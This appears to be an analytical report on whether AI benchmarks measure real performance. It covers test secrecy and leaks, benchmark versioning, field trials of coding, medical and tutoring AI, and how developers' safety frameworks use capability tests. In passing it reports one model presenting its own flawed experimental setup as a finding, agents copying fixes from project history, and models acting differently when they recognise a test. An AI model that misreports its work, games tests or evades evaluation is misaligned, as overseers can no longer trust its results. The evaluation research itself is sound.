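McGregor and colleagues argue that the benchmarks they rated poorly for longevity would last substantially longer if their makers kept more of them confidential. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence for both views is thin. Only four of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were private, so they could have missed even a fairly large benefit from secrecy.

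McGregor and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had reported human scores. For each, they looked at how quickly AI systems moved from the best score at release to one above the human level. Scores on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, rose more slowly between 2019 and the middle of 2024 than scores on the other benchmarks. They say that seven benchmarks are far too few for a conclusion. ARC-AGI also differs from the others in more than its secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues include it among the expert-written benchmarks that have resisted saturation, so they treat it as an example of good question-writing, while McGregor and colleagues treat it as an example of confidentiality.

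The two findings can both be right, because saturation and contamination are different problems. Hiding the refund tasks stops agents from memorising them, but agents can still get better at refunds. If the five best agents all learn to handle nearly every request, their scores will bunch together whether the test is secret or public.

A leaked test can also still appear to separate models well. Suppose three agents each succeed on 80% of unfamiliar requests. One has memorised none of the test, one half of it and one all of it, so they score 80%, 90% and 100%. The scores are far apart even though the agents are equally good, and a measure of crowding would not detect the problem. If the tasks had been hidden, all three agents would have scored near 80%, which would have been much more useful to the shop.

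Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. The LessWrong writer could check some of Pro's tasks because Scale AI had published them. The 858 secret tasks come from other projects but mirror the public set, so they may well share its faults. Outsiders can't check whether they do.

A gap between public and private scores can also have more than one cause. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of Pro's public tasks but only 15.7% of those from startups' private code. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Prior exposure to the public projects could also have contributed, but this comparison can't separate the two causes. Comparing scores on the public tasks and the 858 secret tasks would separate them better, because Scale AI chose the secret tasks to be similar to the public ones.

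### What new test items cost in comparability

Benchmark makers can replace old tasks with new ones. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), a paper on a coding agent, names SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench as benchmarks that use software agents to collect fresh GitHub problems and prepare the tests. Fresh problems guard against memorisation, but they can still be faulty. Pro's tasks also came from project histories, and many turned out to be broken despite human review. Adding tasks every month leaves less time to check them.

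Fresh tasks don't prevent saturation either if they are no harder than the old ones. LiveBench is one example, and LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding programming problems, also had a high saturation index, at 0.77. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, but these are better justified as a defence against memorisation than as a way to distinguish between the best models.

A new version can restore the gaps between models by being harder, but then nobody can compare its scores directly with the old ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows the effect on a benchmark of code quality. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, drew the new tasks from more projects, made them larger and graded them more strictly. It published scores on both versions for six models:

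| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The new version separates the models much better, with the gap between the highest and lowest scores growing from 7.6 points to 21.6. But no simple conversion from old scores to new ones works for all six models. SWE-2 fell from third place to last, and its new score was almost 10 points below the 33.5% or so that a straight line fitted to the other five models would predict. Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, so we can't tell from the table whether SWE-2 had been better prepared for the old tasks or was worse at the new kind of work.

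A buyer with a rule such as "at least 50% on FrontierCode" would have accepted three of these models under version 1.1 and none under version 2.0. Cognition published both sets of scores for the same models, so the buyer can at least see how the scores shifted and set a new threshold to suit the job.

Rotating private sets avoid some of this disruption. The shop's industry association might keep 500 refund tasks secret for a year, then publish them and switch to another 500. Everyone could then inspect the old tasks for faults, while new agents would face tasks they hadn't seen. Comparisons between years would be less precise. Even if both sets were equally hard, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 90% would be about 3.7 points, so a fall from 90% to 88% could be luck. Any difference in difficulty would add to the uncertainty. The association could estimate that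 difference by running a few unchanged older agents on both sets, or by reusing some secret tasks the next year, though those tasks might leak.

Generated variants take less work to produce because a program can turn one refund task into hundreds of altered versions, but an agent can still learn the pattern. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 benchmarks built from templates and the 46 others. Variants also differ in difficulty, so two vendors tested on different random versions may get different scores by chance. Giving every vendor the same newly generated batch solves this, but the batch has to be replaced once vendors have seen it.

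### Expiry dates and audit records

Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. A fixed expiry date is easy to follow but doesn't match how long results stay useful. Many of Pro's tasks were faulty when it was released, so a two-year validity period would not have protected anyone. A customer-service test might stay useful for more than two years if the policy and the agent don't change.

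For the refund agent, it would make more sense to tie expiry to events. The shop could treat a score as out of date when the vendor changes the model, the returns policy changes, or the mix of requests shifts noticeably, and add a yearly check for changes it has missed. It would then have to test more often and would have a shorter record of comparable scores. To keep some scores comparable, the shop can continue running the old tasks alongside the new ones for a while.

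A benchmark that is no longer used to compare leading models can still be worth keeping. For example, a team can use a saturated set of sound refund tasks to detect a bad update or rule out a weak vendor. If a set has wrong answer keys, the team needs to correct them before using it for either purpose.

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. For each benchmark, the audit trail would list what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

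Audit records harm comparability least, because they let researchers correct old scores as well as new ones. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about Verified and Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone who had a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its Pro score on the roughly 512 sound tasks. At a score of 80%, the margin of error would grow only from about 2.9 points to 3.5. The new score would still include any sound tasks the model had memorised, so leak checks would have to accompany it.

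The record also has to cover the testing environment. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in June because agents could find the answers in the project history. The four kinds of fault that OpenAI reported in July don't include this problem, so an agent that had copied the fix would still get full credit in a score recalculated from OpenAI's labels alone.

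## Do benchmark scores predict results in actual use?

A shop can check a benchmark's grading, coverage and leaks and still not know whether agents that score well handle refunds well. That depends on the benchmark's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict outcomes in actual use. To test this for a customer-service benchmark, the shop's industry association would need benchmark scores and records of refund mistakes for the same agents, in the same versions and with the same settings. It would also have to choose the outcome in advance, because complaints, reversed payments and staff corrections are all plausible measures of failure. If it tested 20 independent measures at the 5% significance level, and none was related to the scores, it would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant correlation.

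Measuring the association between benchmark scores and outcomes would also require many agents. With five agents, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.99, so the benchmark could be a nearly perfect predictor or a worthless one. With 30 agents, the interval would be about 0.62 to 0.90.

Shops mostly deploy agents that scored well, which makes the correlation between benchmark scores and results in use look weaker than it is across all agents. Suppose the correlation across all agents is 0.8, but the scores of the deployed ones vary only 30% as much. The correlation among the deployed agents would be only about 0.37, even if the benchmark had screened out the bad ones well. A high correlation can also mislead. If every agent did exactly 8 points worse in the shops than on the benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but every score would overstate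 how well the agent did in the shops.

Very few studies of language models meet all these conditions. Few companies run many agents on the same work, and vendors often replace a model before anyone has collected a long record of its mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from studies that meet only some of the conditions, such as studies that ask experts whether they would accept work that passed a benchmark, or trials of one tool in one place.

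### Would the project accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified scores a model's change to a program only by hidden tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the program. In METR (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI.

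On average, the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 21%. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of the rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 68%. The adjusted average is a little over 30%, and METR puts the gap between the tests and the maintainers at 24 percentage points.

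The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on 47 human changes, which gives the 68% a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap would still be large at either end of that range, at about 18 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. But OpenAI's audit had already found overly strict tests in many of the hardest tasks, so the assumption may somewhat understate the models' performance.

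Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's style, while others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. A company with engineers to tidy up the code might not mind the first kind. But even when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

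The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues and couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. The original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger changes.

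The maintainers' decisions also cast some doubt on the models' ranking by test results. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. METR reports that the gap between test pass rate and adjusted merge rate averages 24.2 points for all five models and 20.6 for the four Claude models, which implies a gap of nearly 39 points for GPT-5. GPT-5's adjusted merge rate would then be about 26%, below the Claude models' average of 33%. GPT-5's gap is larger than chance would usually produce, though the evidence comes from one model on 95 tasks.

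It is less clear whether the gap is growing over time. The test score improved 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR left out GPT-5, and in one of the three projects the merge rate improved faster than the test score.

### Does AI save developers time?

A company that buys a coding tool may care more about how long the work takes than about whether the tool can do it alone. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects the time developers take. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), though the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Leading models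 at the time could solve roughly 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a manager might reasonably have expected AI to speed the developers up.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect.

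METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 70% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, although the average over all ten is 24.5%.

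METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than it had a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

The time savings also varied by task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, which isn't possible from a single benchmark score.

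METR's latest follow-up, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, compares two models without asking anyone to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was more useful for this task. But the pilot covers only two models and one task with an easily measured result, and it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working unaided.

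In the trials, newer models seem to help more, which is consistent with the general rise in benchmark scores. But the trials can't show how large a gain in benchmark score would save a developer an hour, because that would require testing many models with the same people and tasks.

### One model, with patients and with clinicians

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares what models can do alone with what people achieve using them. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would.

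When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. The transcripts show that users often left out important symptoms and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

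Bean and colleagues also tried to predict these results with questions from a medical exam benchmark and with conversations in which a language model played the patient. Neither predicted the failures that occurred with real people. This matters for the refund agent because τ-bench also uses a language model to play the customer. A simulated customer whose instructions include every detail may be much easier to help than a person who has lost the order number. The models in the medical study are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but testing them on complete descriptions wouldn't show whether they are.

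GPT-4o did better in working clinics. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used GPT-4o to read their notes during the visit and warn them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of how they felt later didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

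The clinics also had to get clinicians to act on the warnings. At first, clinicians with the tool ended more than a third of visits with a serious warning unresolved. That share fell to about a fifth after the clinics coached staff and tracked how they used the tool.

GPT-4o had the same medical exam scores in the Nairobi and UK studies, so those scores can't explain why it helped one group of users and not the other. The most likely reasons are that clinicians know which facts to record and can judge a suggestion, and that the tool read their notes, so they didn't have to ask it a good question. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their numerical results aren't directly comparable. But a hospital that wants to know what a model will do for its patients has to specify who will use it and how.

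### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 also found very different effects. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress, and enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest students gained most.

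*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools made only small gains with the Khan Academy learning site and its AI tutor, similar to the gains from the site without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

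These results don't show that benchmark scores failed to predict learning. The trials used different products, students and measures of success, and none compared learning across tutors with different benchmark scores. To test a benchmark, researchers would have to give several tutors to similar classes in the same schools and see whether students learned more from the higher-scoring ones.

The trials show that a tutor's effect depends heavily on the setting. Even a tutor that explains mathematics well can't help students who don't use it. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may partly explain the larger effect there, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure. A school choosing a tutor would learn more from a trial in similar classrooms than from a small difference in mathematics benchmark scores.

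### Tests made from real work

Another approach is to give models real work and grade it as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with its own jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

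*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models' work by the share of requirements it met, and only a score of 100% would make it acceptable to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at 65%. Every piece of work would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who saw only the 65% average wouldn't know that the main conclusion was wrong.

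Benchmark scores gave a rough idea of which models would do better on the real tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which tied for first on those tasks, were also among the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That October, GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Fable 5.1 had 166. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks, and they were also six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

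Benchmark scores were much less informative about whether any model was good enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November. Later that month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real Epoch AI tasks. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index. Epoch AI could not have predicted this from a score of 174, because the scale doesn't mark the point at which a model can do the job.

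The test also has weaknesses as a measure of how much work AI can do. It covers a handful of tasks at one research organisation. Meeting every requirement at the first attempt is a strict standard that employees may sometimes miss too, just as the maintainers rejected a third of the human code. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks understate what AI can do at Epoch AI, which now partly automates that step.

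The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark built from real freelance projects, has a similar standard but covers more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a project counts as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 achieved the July result, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is consistent with the METR pilot, in which it was more useful than Opus 4.6. But a client who hired Fable 5 for its top score would still have had to reject about five out of six projects.

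Benchmarks with professional-looking tasks differ in how closely they match real work. In APEX-Agents, for example, bankers, consultants and lawyers write tasks from scratch. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and that it's unclear how far this moved the tasks away from these professionals' normal work.

### Forecasting success from a task's demands

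A buyer with a new kind of task has no past results to consult. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to forecast a model's success from what the task requires. Their method, ADeLe, has a language model rate each task on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of various subjects, and features such as how unusual the task is. The researchers applied the method to about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks and collected 15 models' results on them.

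The results give each language model a profile of its ability on each scale. Ability is roughly the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. To predict success on a task, the researchers train a separate statistical model for each language model. This statistical model takes the task's 18 ratings and returns a probability of success.

A version with a single scale shows how this could help the shop. Let $d$ be how much reasoning a request demands and $\theta$ the agent's ability, and suppose that

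$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\theta-d)}}.$$

An agent with an ability of 3.5 would get about 95% of level-2 requests right and 27% of level-4 requests. If 5% of the shop's requests were at level 4 and the rest at level 2, its expected success rate would be about 92%. If 20% were at level 4, the rate would be about 82%. The shop could make this forecast by rating its past requests, without running the agent on them.

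ADeLe predicted with about 88% accuracy whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would succeed on individual tasks. Such predictions are much more useful than an average score because they distinguish between tasks. But the 88% should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success, which would be 85% for a model that succeeds on 85% of tasks. A business deciding whether to deploy a model would also need the predicted probabilities to be well calibrated.

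More importantly, the new tasks were benchmark items with clear instructions and known answers. ADeLe is evidence that results on some benchmark tasks can predict results on others. That alone doesn't show it would have predicted the confused conversations in Bean and colleagues' medical study, where most of the difficulty came from what users left out. The shop could check whether ADeLe works on its own requests by forecasting results for a few hundred of them and then running the agent on them.

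### Which model is better, and how often will it fail?

The favourable and unfavourable results are easier to reconcile if we split an agent's success rate into three parts. For model $m$ in setting $s$, write

$$y_{ms}=a_m+b_s+c_{ms},$$

where $a_m$ is how good the model is in general, $b_s$ is how easy the setting is for all models, and $c_{ms}$ is how much better or worse this model does in this setting than the other two terms would suggest. The difference between two models in the same setting is

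$$y_{1s}-y_{2s}=(a_1-a_2)+(c_{1s}-c_{2s}).$$

$b_s$ no longer appears, so a benchmark can rank two models correctly for a shop whose customers are far more difficult than the benchmark's, as long as neither model is especially suited or unsuited to that shop. To predict how often one of them will fail there, the buyer also needs $b_s$, which no number of benchmark results from elsewhere can supply.

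This fits most of the evidence. The leaders on Epoch AI's index also did well on its real tasks, but their index scores didn't indicate how far short they would fall. The medical studies used the same model in two settings, so differences in general ability can't explain the contrast. Benchmark scores are still a reasonable way to shorten a list of vendors, but the evidence gives much less support for treating a score as the expected success rate. In the maintainer study, a buyer who read the test results as merge rates would have been wrong by more than 20 points on average.

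A buyer who tests one model locally and applies the same difference between test score and local result to other models can get a wrong forecast. In the maintainer study, the four Claude models' adjusted merge rates averaged about 21 points below their test scores. Subtracting 21 points from GPT-5's test score of 64% gives a forecast of about 43%, but its implied merge rate was only 26%. The term $c_{ms}$ was too large to ignore, apparently because of GPT-5's coding style.

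Benchmark scores can also mislead when comparing models from the same vendor. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of tasks that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but METR found only a minimal increase in changes the maintainers would merge. Most of the progress was in changes that now worked but weren't written well enough to accept. A company would have gained almost nothing from the upgrade unless its engineers cleaned up the code before merging it.

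## Can capability tests justify a release decision on safety grounds?

Before the shop could buy its refund agent, the developer of the underlying model had to decide whether to release the model. The shop cares whether the agent works reliably, but the developer also has to ask whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers.

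An unreliable model can still be dangerous. An agent that succeeds one time in ten is useless to a business that needs consistent results, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of producing a working attack, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one. When the attacker can tell which attempt worked, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is a better measure of the risk than the average score.

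### Ruling a capability in or out

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer has a test on which 90% of models with this ability would score high, but 20% of models without it would too, perhaps because they have memorised textbook answers. A low score then cuts the chance that the model has the ability from 10% to about 1.4%. A high score raises it only to 33%, so the model probably still can't do it.

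If the testers had used a clumsy prompt and given the model no tools, perhaps only 40% of models with the ability would score high. A low score would then leave a 7.7% chance that the model has the ability, which isn't much lower than the chance before testing.

The developer's decision also depends on what a mistake would cost. If safeguards cost €1 million, and releasing a capable model without them would do €50 million of damage on average, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is capable exceeds 2%. On these invented figures, the high score justifies safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. The low score on the good test justifies release without them, but the low score on the poor test doesn't, so a low score can support release only if the testers got the model to do its best.

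Capability tests can underestimate a model unless testers work to draw out its best performance. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on member practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, recommends testing versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer, and someone who got around the refusals after release could still use the ability. The report also recommends leaving a margin for better prompts and tools, which often appear soon after a release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

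### Benchmarks, bottlenecks and simulated attacks

Developers can test for dangerous capabilities cheaply with benchmarks, or at much greater expense with experts and human volunteers. The cheapest approach in the Frontier Model Forum report is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it is probably no more dangerous than the older one. The developer only needs to know which model scores higher, and benchmark faults that affect both models equally partly cancel out.

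A model can still be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. For example, a model that can interpret photographs of laboratory work might need thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable. Developers also can't use this comparison to clear their most capable model, which is usually the one people worry about most, because they have no stronger model that they have already judged safe.

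For those models, developers can look for a bottleneck, a difficult step that stops most people from causing the harm. Experts might decide that novices trying to make a weapon mostly fail because they lack practical laboratory skills. The developer then tests whether the model can supply those skills, often with specialised questions that human experts have also answered. If novices using the model still perform far below the experts, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains.

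This conclusion depends on the experts having found the right bottleneck. A model that fails a test of inventing new weapons might still help someone make a known one. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail the test alone, if one is good at planning and the other is good at carrying out the plan.

The most direct method is to simulate a large part of an attack. Researchers might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the procedure, some with the model and some with only ordinary internet resources. These trials are expensive, and small ones can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24 points. This result is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

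The trial can also exaggerate the danger. Its organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum regards simulations as the most direct widely available measure of risk, but says there is no agreed way to estimate real-world harm from their results.

### How a safety framework turns results into action

Several developers have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they will take if a model has one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

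OpenAI's process starts with automated tests, with scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. Deeper checks, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model, can follow. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards. Each level is a written description. For example, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable research engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, points out that the framework doesn't give details of the tests. Somebody at OpenAI has to judge which test results correspond to the description.

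OpenAI applied the framework on August 6, 2026, to an upcoming model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, the company said that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. These results, together with expert assessments, led it to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI acted because it no longer had good enough evidence that Astra couldn't carry out an unprecedented attack, even though it hadn't shown that the model could. A framework should work this way when a mistake could do serious harm.

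A month earlier, when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The faults that matter most in a safety case differ from those that matter most to a buyer. A lenient grader might persuade the shop to buy a bad agent, but on a test of dangerous abilities it would only lead to unnecessary precautions. An overly strict grader is more dangerous on such a test. Suppose a model solves 75% of the tasks, but a third of the tasks have tests that reject every correct solution. The model scores only 50%, so a developer that investigates further at 60% would wrongly decide not to investigate.

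The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also begins with tests. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a serious risk without safeguards. Early-warning evaluations have alert thresholds that a model is meant to trigger before it reaches one of these levels. The company then works out a response, and if the model has reached a critical level, it reviews a safety case before general release. A test score can trigger the alert, but the release decision depends on people's judgment of the safety case.

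Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, says that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, the company publishes a report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning about the level of risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

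Benchmarks still supply much of the evidence, even for outside reviewers. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. It called its assessment preliminary. The 212 scores covered far more than METR could have tested in that time, but nearly all the measurements came from Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

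### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, though no new benchmark result or model had triggered the decision. The company worries that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, other dangerous capabilities could appear too quickly for anyone to prepare.

According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In this second case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

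Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year. At a speed-up of $r$, a year's improvement would be

$$9^r,$$

so doubling the rate would make training 81 times as effective in a year, not 18 times.

Measuring $r$ is difficult, and Anthropic's first attempts were not very convincing. For its February 2026 risk report, the company used internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. METR (2026) found in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

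In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.97 would make training about 76 times as effective in a year, compared with 81 times for a speed-up of two, and nobody could measure that difference reliably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. These two judgments are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before models pose a high risk.

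METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

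This range is too wide to settle whether the speed-up had reached two, and informed readers disagreed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it by mid-July.

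Anthropic announced its decision in an amended securities filing. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 saying it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future progress.

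There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research that caused it has finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing omits how much acceleration the company expects and when, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

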